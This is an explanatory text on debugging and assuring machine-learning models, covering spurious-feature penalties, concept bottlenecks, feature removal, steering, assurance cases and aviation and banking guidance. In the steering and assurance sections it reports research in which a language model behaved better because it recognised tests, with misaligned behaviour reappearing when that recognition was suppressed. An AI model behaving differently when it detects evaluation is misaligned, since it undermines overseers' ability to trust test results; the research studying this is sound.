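The hospital's rule list predicts disease if there is a tag, otherwise predicts disease if there is a lesion, and otherwise predicts no disease. It is right about 939 of 1,000 patients. If a radiologist deletes the rule about tags, the prediction changes to no disease for the 107 patients who have a tag but no lesion. The new prediction is wrong for 98 of them and right for nine, so the list's accuracy falls from 93.9 to 85 per cent.

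At a second hospital with the same mix of patients, staff tag every radiograph, so the original list predicts disease for everyone and is right half the time. The edited list is still right 85 per cent of the time. Anyone who tested the edit only at the first hospital would have wrongly rejected it.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a real model with this problem. It was meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients, and it had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals in the data had given patients with asthma better care, so those patients did better. A doctor who saw the rule would know to remove it, even though the hospital's own records would support it.

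### Penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has no rule to delete, but an engineer can change the objective that it learns from. Ross and colleagues let a person mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, then penalise the network during training for being sensitive to them. The network learns by minimising

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + *λ₁* Σₙ Σⱼ (*Aₙⱼ* × ∂/∂*xₙⱼ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ*)² + *λ₂* Σᵢ *θᵢ*²

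The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *yₙₖ* is 1 if example *n* belongs to category *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷₙₖ* is the probability the network gives that category. The second term contains the correction. *Aₙⱼ* is 1 if someone has marked feature *j* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if that feature, *xₙⱼ*, changed slightly, so the term is large when the network is sensitive to features it should ignore. The last term keeps the network's weights, *θᵢ*, small. *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the strength of the second and last terms.

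Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their network classified 96 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly. They then added a small grey square to a corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images classified 99.6 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and retrained the network with the penalty, its test accuracy returned to about 96 per cent.

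In another test, the misleading features were still informative. The researchers added flower measurements to medical records of tumours, so that either set of features helped to predict the label. The network averaged 92 per cent accuracy with the flower measurements and 81 per cent when the researchers removed them from the test data. Adding the penalty made accuracy almost the same with or without them.

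These conditions were favourable because the researchers had added the misleading features themselves and could mark them exactly. An engineer could mark a hospital tag exactly too, but she would struggle to mark a blur that affects the whole image. Marking also takes work. In a third experiment, on tiny coloured images, the team needed to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data, to change what the network relied on. They cut this to 50 by including marked examples in every batch of training data.

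Penalising a network for using one signal can also make it rely on another. In that experiment, the network could tell the two classes of coloured images apart by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. It always learned the corner rule, but switched to the other when the team penalised the corners. Both rules were correct in that experiment, but a classifier that can no longer use a hospital tag might switch to another spurious signal, such as the padding around the image.

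Ross and colleagues used this switching when nobody knew which features to mark. They trained a network, marked the features it was most sensitive to, trained another, and repeated this to get a series of models for an expert to choose from. On the digits, the second model recovered the ordinary accuracy without anyone pointing out the squares. Some later models went back to using the squares, so the expert's choice mattered.

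The engineer also can't set the strength of the penalty, *λ₁*, by checking accuracy on held-out data if those data contain the same misleading signal. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing *λ₁* until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. If *λ₁* is much larger, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

### Correcting a concept

A radiologist usually can't retrain a model, but she may notice that it has misread an image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a design that lets her correct it. The model works in two stages:

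*ŷ* = *f(g(x))*

The first stage, *g*, takes the knee radiograph *x* and estimates a list of concepts, such as whether there is a bone spur. The second stage, *f*, predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. If the model has classified a smudge as a bone spur, the radiologist can change that value and immediately get a new prediction.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. No radiologist took part in the experiment, and the simulation treated the recorded values as correct. A doctor in a clinic would have to notice the model's mistakes and might introduce new ones.

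The correction also works only if the value labelled "bone spur" represents bone spurs. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with too little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing its estimates with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. A model can be accurate even when its concept labels mean nothing. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough concepts, the second stage can make accurate predictions when the first stage's weights are random.

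Corrections that improve a model overall can still spoil some of its correct predictions. Shi and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent by correcting concepts. This fixed 41.08 per cent of the errors and spoiled 2.67 per cent of the correct predictions, or about 750 fixed and 218 spoiled for every 10,000 photographs.

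The radiologist's correction applies to one patient and leaves the model unchanged, so the next smudge may cause the same mistake. But using concepts can also make a model less dependent on spurious signals from the start. Koh and colleagues tested this with photographs of 200 species of bird. They gave each species its own kind of background, such as a forest path, in the training images, then switched the backgrounds around in the test images. The table compares accuracy on this test with accuracy on the original photographs, for models trained separately on each dataset.

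| Model | Original photographs | Switched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Concept model, both stages trained together | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Concept model, second stage trained on estimated concepts | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Concept model, second stage trained on true concepts | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The table shows the benefit of the design alone, because nobody corrected any concepts in this test. The concept models relied less on the background because species with different backgrounds share concepts such as black wings. They still misclassified about half of the birds when the backgrounds changed, and they were somewhat less accurate on the original photographs. Developers also need training images with labelled concepts, which can be expensive.

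The training method that gives the best predictions isn't necessarily the one that makes correction most effective. On the radiographs, the model whose second stage was trained on the true concepts did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but did best once the researchers had corrected all ten concepts.

### Removing a feature inside the model

An engineer may also be able to remove a spurious signal from a finished model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that removes features a sparse autoencoder has found in a language model. Researchers usually test it on a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts each person's profession. In the training biographies, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier can use gender instead of evidence about the job.

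1. The engineer finds the features that have the most effect on the classifier's output.
2. She looks at the text that activates each one. Some respond to medical or academic terms, while others respond to "he" or to women's names.
3. She sets the gender features to zero.
4. She can then retrain the final layer of the classifier on the features that remain.

The explanation is essential here because the engineer uses it to decide what to remove. The team couldn't easily run the same procedure on individual neurons, since they couldn't tell from a neuron's activity whether it represented gender or profession.

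Researchers test the repaired classifier on biographies in which gender no longer predicts profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) compares the repaired classifier's accuracy with that of the biased classifier and that of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. Suppose the biased classifier scores 60 per cent, the one trained on the right concept scores 90, and the repaired one scores 84. The removal has then closed 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 80 per cent of it.

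In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), this kind of removal made the classifier less dependent on gender than rival methods did, and most of the improvement came from setting features to zero. However, the researchers used balanced biographies, not human judgement, to find the features most responsible for predicting gender, and tried removing between one and 200 of them. An engineer who had balanced biographies could train the classifier on them instead. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats a classifier trained that way as the upper limit on what removal can achieve. In that study, the researchers picked the gender features by hand, which is a better test of what an engineer could do without balanced data.

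### Corrections that need no explanation

Training on better data is an alternative to all these methods. If a tag is equally common on the radiographs of diseased and healthy patients, it doesn't predict the disease, and a classifier is unlikely to learn to use it. An engineer has to know about the tag to balance the data this way, so an explanation may still help her. She could also collect radiographs from several hospitals without knowing which signals differ between them.

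Some explanations identify the data that need changing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of robot learning in which researchers used influence scores to find demonstrations that harmed performance. After removing them, the researchers got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data.

A hospital that can't retrain its classifier can still change the threshold at which a score counts as a positive result. The classifier in the earlier Shapley example gives a radiograph 0.9 for a tag and a lesion, 0.8 for a tag alone, 0.4 for a lesion alone and 0.2 for neither. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels every tagged radiograph positive and every untagged one negative. It therefore classifies 98 per cent of patients correctly at the first hospital, but only 50 per cent at the second, where every radiograph has a tag. Raising the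 threshold to 0.85 increases accuracy at the second hospital to 85 per cent and lowers it at the first to 89.1 per cent. At a third hospital that uses no tags, no score would reach 0.85, so the classifier would miss every diseased patient.

Each hospital could use its own labelled cases to choose a suitable threshold without knowing why the classifier behaves as it does. But changing the threshold can't make the classifier rank a patient with only a lesion above a patient with only a tag, so it won't fix the fault at a hospital that has both kinds of patient.

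The classifier could also refer patients with intermediate scores to a radiologist instead of classifying them. If the first hospital refers every patient who scores between 0.3 and 0.85, the radiologist sees 164 of the 1,000 patients, and the classifier makes three mistakes among the other 836. At the second hospital, the radiologist sees 550 patients, and the classifier wrongly reports disease in 50 of the remaining 450. Referral catches many errors whose cause nobody has found, but it takes up the radiologist's time and misses the errors the classifier makes confidently.

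Orgad and colleagues see a role for interpretability here too, because signals inside a model can help predict when it will fail. A system can use these predictions to decide whether to return the model's answer or pass the case on. They cite a study in which routing questions by uncertainty matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98 per cent lower cost.

### Steering compared with simply asking

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would let people steer language models, that is, control them by turning internal features up or down. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They tried to get the model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. They intervened at four places in the models, using 500 concepts for each.

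Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for how well it included the concept, followed the request and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request scores zero.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
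| Prompting | The instructions to the model | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One internal direction, learned from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | The average internal difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | One internal feature | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues also scored how well each method detected a concept, using the chance that it would rank a text with the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Finding a feature that detects a concept is evidently different from finding one that changes what the model writes.

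Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders scored low partly because their features, which had been labelled automatically, had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features by matching them with the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, the autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in the earlier study, though not as well as prompting.

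Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site and layer of the model. Their result shows that some features are good controls, but not that an engineer would find one for the particular fault she wants to fix. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products. Wu and colleagues had found that stronger steering made models worse at following requests.

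Neither study tried to correct a fault. A user can easily add a topic to an answer by asking for it in a prompt, since developers train these models to follow prompts. Steering may be more useful when a request won't work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discussed an example from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

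They had found the direction by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model. The intervention may also have had side effects, and Google DeepMind describes ruling these out as a central difficulty in such work.

### Should research aim at results or understanding?

Results like these have led some researchers to question what interpretability research is for. Orgad and colleagues would judge it by whether its findings about models are actionable, meaning that they lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, towards some goal outside interpretability. They assess this on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. A vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on concreteness. Validation requires evidence that the proposed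 action works.

For methods that change a model, they propose comparing the method with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and checking that the model's unrelated abilities remain intact. The penalty that Ross and colleagues devised did well on its target, but the evidence for it is incomplete by this standard, because they compared it with doing nothing and not with the simpler remedy of painting over the squares or randomising their shades.

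Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already changed direction in this way. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity with few features, but later decided that this measure revealed little about their usefulness. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the researchers had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

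The team now starts with a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal, and tries the simplest methods first. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset for the purpose when researchers already know what they want to study. The same division appeared in debugging, between suggesting a fault and confirming it.

Critics of this approach point out that a measure can improve without anyone understanding the model better. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and intervention will end up pursuing only intervention, because its results are easier to see. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a lie detector could similarly get a perfect score on a test but miss strategic deception, if it catches only explicit admissions such as a model writing that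 it should lie now.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that a fix is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. He compares making fixes without that knowledge to repairing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. The coloured images support his concern, since a network that stops using one rule may adopt another that nobody has tested. But complete understanding may be impossible. A reply to Gao's post points out that a person would have to show that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the explanation.

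Gao answers the charge that such work lacks measurable progress by citing his own team's research. The team can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen internal components, whereas a 2022 study of a similarly complex behaviour needed more than two dozen much larger ones. But the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the result doesn't yet help anyone correct an existing model.

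Other critics argue that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would change the world. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) gives the example of Galileo. His telescope was valuable for spotting distant ships, but he pointed it at the sky and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the post.

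The two sides are closer than their titles suggest when curiosity-driven research has to help answer a question like this. Google DeepMind also allows projects driven by curiosity, but it aims to limit exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test the results. Bau wants researchers to pursue long-term science even when they have no practical reason to. Orgad and colleagues accept that such work has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what it eventually allows people to do.

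## What can explanations add to the case for deploying a system?

After engineers have debugged a classifier, somebody still has to decide whether to deploy it. In safety-critical industries, developers often support that decision with an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system in a stated use, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier that detects arthritis on knee radiographs. The claim might be that the classifier is wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 radiographs of adults at this hospital. The evidence might be a test in which it classified 3,000 radiographs without a mistake. The argument has to show that those radiographs resemble the ones the hospital will take next year, and that radiologists labelled them correctly. If either assumption is false, the claim may be false even though the test result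 is genuine.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence explainability* why such a case is harder to make for a trained model. Engineers who write conventional safety-critical software define its requirements at the start, refine them at each stage, and verify that the finished system meets them. Machine learning developers train a model, measure its performance and adjust it until the results are good enough. The standards of 2021 gave them no basis for assurance. McDermid and colleagues think machine learning is unlikely to reach the rigour of conventional software, and that explanations may therefore become more important in assurance.

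### What a test without failures shows

If a classifier fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A classifier that failed once in 1,000 cases would pass such a test less than one time in 20, so the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

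For large tests without failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 radiographs came from 300 patients, ten from each, and the classifier always got a patient's radiographs all right or all wrong, the test would provide only 300 independent cases, and the limit would be about 1 per cent.

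The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the hospital is about to replace its scanner, and only 30 of the 3,000 radiographs came from the new model. Thirty successes show that the failure rate on the new scanner's images is below about 9.5 per cent, which is the relevant figure once the old scanner is gone. If the test included no images from the new scanner, it alone would set no limit on the failure rate for those images.

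The hospital could test the classifier on 3,000 radiographs from the new scanner, but it may not have them yet. The patients, the staff and the way they position a knee may also change, and nobody can test every combination in advance.

### Which gaps an explanation could fill

An explanation could help the hospital work out which changes matter. Suppose the old scanner prints a small marker on radiographs of patients from the arthritis clinic, and the new one doesn't. If the classifier relies on the marker, its 3,000 successes are a poor guide to how it will perform next year. If it relies on the bones, the hospital has more reason to expect similar results, although the new scanner may also change how bones look.

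A heat map that highlights the marker can suggest testing whether the model relies on it, but doesn't settle the question, since heat maps can highlight a marker that a sound model ignores. The engineer should remove the marker from many radiographs and see whether the outputs change. If she does this for 3,000 independent radiographs and no output changes, the earlier calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that removing the marker changes fewer than about 0.1 per cent of outputs.

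Explanations can also help show whether anyone has understood a failure. Suppose the classifier misses several patients after the new scanner arrives, and the engineer blames the missing marker. If she is right, adding the marker to those patients' images should correct the outputs. If it doesn't, the cause may be something else, such as the new scanner's contrast, and the hospital can't yet tell which other patients are at risk.

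The engineer might then paint over the markers in the training data and retrain the classifier. Even if the new version classifies the missed patients correctly, it may have switched to another spurious signal, much as one of Ross and colleagues' networks switched between rules. She needs to try it on new radiographs, with and without markers. She also has to repeat the original test, because the 3,000 successes came from the old model.

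A language model may behave differently in testing than in use because it recognises the test. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment that Google DeepMind discussed, misaligned behaviour reappeared when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. In an assurance case, this evidence would count against the assumption that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. It is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it doesn't provide a better estimate of how the model will behave in use, because the intervention may have had side effects.

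### Two models with the same accuracy

McDermid and colleagues illustrate the value of explanations with two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The researchers trained the networks on 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on another 231. The convolutional network was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other network 87.1 per cent. With so few admissions, the 0.6-point difference is too small to tell which is more accurate.

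The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity for a neutral reference input. Both networks relied heavily on a scale of how alert the patient was. The convolutional network also gave weight to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, both of which clinicians normally consider. It gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, while the other network gave more weight to age and gender.

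McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone isn't enough to judge whether a model is suitable for giving safety-critical advice. The example gives a regulator a reason to ask why gender affects the second network's predictions, but it doesn't show that the first network is safer. McDermid and colleagues warn against inferring that the first is less biased, because removing a protected characteristic from a model rarely removes the risk of bias. They also don't report testing the networks at another hospital, which would have shown whether the one with the more plausible features kept its accuracy better.

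More broadly, they propose choosing an explanation method by asking who needs the explanation, for what purpose and when. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs a global explanation of the model before deployment, to establish confidence and check compliance. An accident investigator needs both global and local explanations after the event, and might use counterfactuals to find out what would have changed the output. A clinician needs a local explanation while there is still time to reject the prediction.

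The researchers based these pairings on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them. Some of the pairings are doubtful. For regulators, the researchers suggest interpretable models, influential training examples and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a mistake. But they also describe influential and adversarial examples as better suited to making a model robust during training than to explaining it. An adversarial example may still be useful in an assurance case as evidence of a weakness.

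An explanation method also can't justify the choices behind a model. It may show that a network uses age, but the developers have to justify using age and their choice of training data. McDermid and colleagues therefore see explanations as one part of an assurance case in which people answer for their decisions. After deployment, explanations of individual predictions could help keep the case up to date by showing whether its original assumptions still hold.

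### Guidance for aircraft and banks

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides explanations by reader in its March 2024 concept paper. McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division, but EASA's comes with numbered objectives for companies seeking approval.

| | Development and investigation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers |
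| What the explanation should help them do | Connect inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour | Judge whether a particular decision or action is appropriate |
| Main requirements | Suitable methods for the whole model or for single outputs, and enough recorded data to reconstruct what happened | Clear and relevant information, with a level of detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise |

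The need for explanations during operation depends on how people work with the system. If a system only improves the display of nearby aircraft, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. A system that recommends a diversion airport has to help the pilot assess its recommendation. A fully autonomous system has no end user who needs an explanation during operation, but engineers and investigators still need explanations at other times.

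EASA doesn't accept explanations as a substitute for evidence of performance. Its paper makes "learning assurance", the process that establishes confidence in a trained model's performance and intended behaviour, a prerequisite for explainability. Several of the paper's explainability objectives cover something other than the model's reasoning. For example, the system should estimate its confidence in each output and detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions in which the developer guarantees its performance. Detecting such inputs could warn an airline that the system's test results no longer apply, even if nobody could say what the model relies on.

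EASA also distinguishes explaining a system from making people trust it. If an explanation shows a pilot that the system is malfunctioning, it should lower her trust. A developer who judged explanations by how much they increased trust would count that explanation as a failure.

EASA is still developing this guidance. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also suggested that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully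 and independently verifies its outputs. An airline could then rely on those checks for assurance, without anyone explaining how the tool works.

Explanations have an even smaller role in American banking guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance divides model validation into three activities. A review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether it still performs as expected when customers or markets change.

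The guidance mentions interpretability only under conceptual soundness. It says that examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A lender could therefore use feature attributions to support its choice of a black box, or it could instead compare it with another model. Even if the lender bought the model from a vendor that keeps the code secret, the guidance recommends understanding the model's design and monitoring its results.

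The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act against a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, along with deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that a loan manager wrote by hand would therefore probably be excluded. The guidance would probably cover a rule list that CORELS learned from past loans, even if it is just as easy to read, because the list rests on a statistical claim about borrowers that somebody has to check.

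### Can validation replace explanation?

Some critics would leave explanations out of the case for deployment altogether. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews several of their arguments, including one from medicine by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. The justification for using a drug comes from randomised trials rather than an account of its mechanism.

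London adds that relying on theory can do harm, as when doctors gave patients damaging treatments that seemed to make sense. A plausible explanation could similarly lead a hospital to choose a worse classifier. If one of the ventilator networks had been clearly more accurate in a large and representative trial, London's argument would support choosing it whether or not its features looked sensible.

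Like Bordt and colleagues, Rozario and Čevora (2023) warn in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that a developer can choose the explanation that suits it, for instance one that makes a biased model look fair. In some of their consultancy projects, clients preferred the simplified explanation to the model, even though the explanation was much less accurate. These are anecdotes, but they describe a real risk that a readable explanation in an assurance case will persuade people more than its evidence warrants. Rozario and Čevora recommend rigorous validation, with enough access to the data and code for outsiders to repeat it. They still consider explanations useful for developing and monitoring models.

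Durán and Jongsma, whose position Buijsman also discusses, make a more theoretical version of the argument. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A doctor can then be justified in believing a reliable classifier's output without knowing the reasons for it. An explanation would only move the problem, because she would need grounds for believing the explanation, and perhaps a second method to explain the one that produced it.

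Buijsman replies that the chain can stop, because someone can check a counterfactual directly. This is right, but it concedes part of Durán and Jongsma's position, since the explanation then supports the case for deployment because it has passed a test.

Buijsman replies to London that a drug is different from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still give a reason for prescribing it, for example that it helped similar patients in trials. Because a classifier assists or replaces the doctor's judgement, he thinks we can reasonably ask for reasons for its outputs too. But the doctor's reason is evidence of the drug's reliability, and a hospital could similarly say that it follows the classifier because the classifier was right about 3,000 similar patients.

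The comparison with medicines is more clearly flawed when conditions change. A trial supports a drug for patients like those who took part, and a doctor treating other patients has to judge whether the result applies to them. Knowing the mechanism helps, as it did with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. A classifier may also depend on things that have nothing to do with the patient's body, such as a printed marker, and these can disappear suddenly. Its past reliability doesn't show whether losing them would make it less accurate.

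Supporters of validation can answer that the hospital should monitor the classifier and retest it after every important change. Drug regulators also monitor medicines after approval. This works well when new cases are plentiful and mistakes are found quickly, but less well for a lender that waits years to learn who has defaulted, or for an aircraft system whose first failure could be fatal. Explanations have most to add in cases like these, where people need to anticipate a failure before they have enough data to measure it.

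Robbins, a third critic in Buijsman's review, objects that people can use an explanation to judge a model only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could write those considerations down as rules and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers that people often recognise good judgement without being able to put it into rules. A driving examiner can tell that a learner braked for the wrong reason but couldn't write a complete set of rules for driving. Similarly, a radiologist may know that a printed marker isn't evidence of arthritis without being able to specify how to recognise the disease from pixels.

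### When an interpretation counts as evaluation

To support a claim about unfamiliar conditions, an explanation has to do more than look sensible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an interpretation of a model counts as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

The hospital's suspicion about the marker can meet all three conditions. It is falsifiable because removing the marker might leave the outputs unchanged. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same dependence, including on radiographs unlike the training data. It is predictive if the engineer can say beforehand which of the new scanner's radiographs the classifier will get wrong.

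Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model responds to these people and leads it to choose the masculine form. An analyst who examines only the training data can't tell whether the unit represents doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Testing the model on sentences about female doctors or male nurses could distinguish the two, because a unit that represents doctors should respond to the female doctors, while one that represents men should respond to the male nurses.

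A model may not use a shortcut that exists in its training data. In popular datasets for testing whether one sentence follows from another, models could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. But Lee and colleagues cite a later study in which models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily use that shortcut. An assurance case that inferred a fault in the model from the dataset alone could therefore be wrong.

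They rate four families of methods against their conditions. Two of these are attention weights, which show how much a language model draws on each part of its input, and probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property, such as gender, from a model's internal activity.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
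| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data researchers use to find them. In one study, researchers used chats to identify a feature associated with refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A developer who cited that feature as evidence of safe behaviour would have to limit the claim to chats.

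The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and they apply to whole families of methods. But an assurance case depends on particular claims, and a weak method can still produce a claim that passes every test, as a heat map did with the copyright tag on horse pictures.

It's much harder to show that a model has no hidden dependence of this kind, which is often what regulators want to know. EASA's goals for explanations include the "absence of unintended behaviours". A search that finds nothing is evidence of this only to the extent that it would have found a fault if there had been one. Researchers can estimate how likely that is by planting faults. Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and a search finds 60 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Among 100 models, it would find 12 of the 20 faulty ones and pass 88 models, eight of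 them faulty. A clean result would therefore reduce the chance of a fault from 20 to about 9 per cent, or by less if accidental faults are harder to find than planted ones.

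## How does the goal decide which explanation is adequate?

An explanation is adequate if it helps a particular person do a particular task better than they could without it. A heat map may give an engineer a useful lead but be useless to a patient, while a rule simple enough for the patient to follow may hide the fault the engineer is looking for. Anyone choosing an explanation method therefore needs to decide what it is for before judging how good it is.

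### A procedure in four steps

1. Name the person who will use the explanation and the action she will take.
2. State what the explanation has to get right for that action to succeed.
3. Choose a test that the explanation could fail.
4. Compare the result with what she would achieve without the explanation.

The same event can raise different questions for different people. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

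Asking people whether they like an explanation is a weak test. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the form of an explanation. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) recommend showing the explanation only to a randomly chosen group and measuring performance instead. If that group does no better than the others, the claim that the explanation is useful has failed.

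For debugging, they suggest that researchers first agree on why a model made each of several mistakes, for example because something hid part of the object in a photograph. Developers then try to diagnose the mistakes with or without explanations. But researchers can see that the object was partly hidden without knowing whether this caused the mistake. They can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves, so that they know the cause.

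In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) consider explanations unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they can trust it despite its flaws. They give the example of software that sorts post by postal code.

The table applies the procedure to the main goals.

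| Goal and user | What has to be right | A test that could fail | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a decision (person affected) | The facts and criteria actually applied | See whether readers can predict the outcome of similar cases | A short rule from a readable model, or a minimal sufficient reason |
| Contest a decision (person affected) | The recorded data and the facts that would reverse the decision | Correct a fact and run the model again | The data, with every single-fact counterfactual |
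| Get a different result next time (person affected) | Changes she can make that will still work when she reapplies | Make the changes and run the model then in use | Counterfactuals limited to feasible changes |
| Accept or overrule a prediction (clinician or loan officer) | Signs that separate wrong predictions from right ones | Compare decisions made with and without the explanation | Evidence that is quick to check, and the model's confidence |
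| Debug a model (engineer) | What the model relies on, especially when it is wrong | Change the suspected feature and count the changed outputs | Grouped heat maps to suggest faults, and altered inputs to confirm them |
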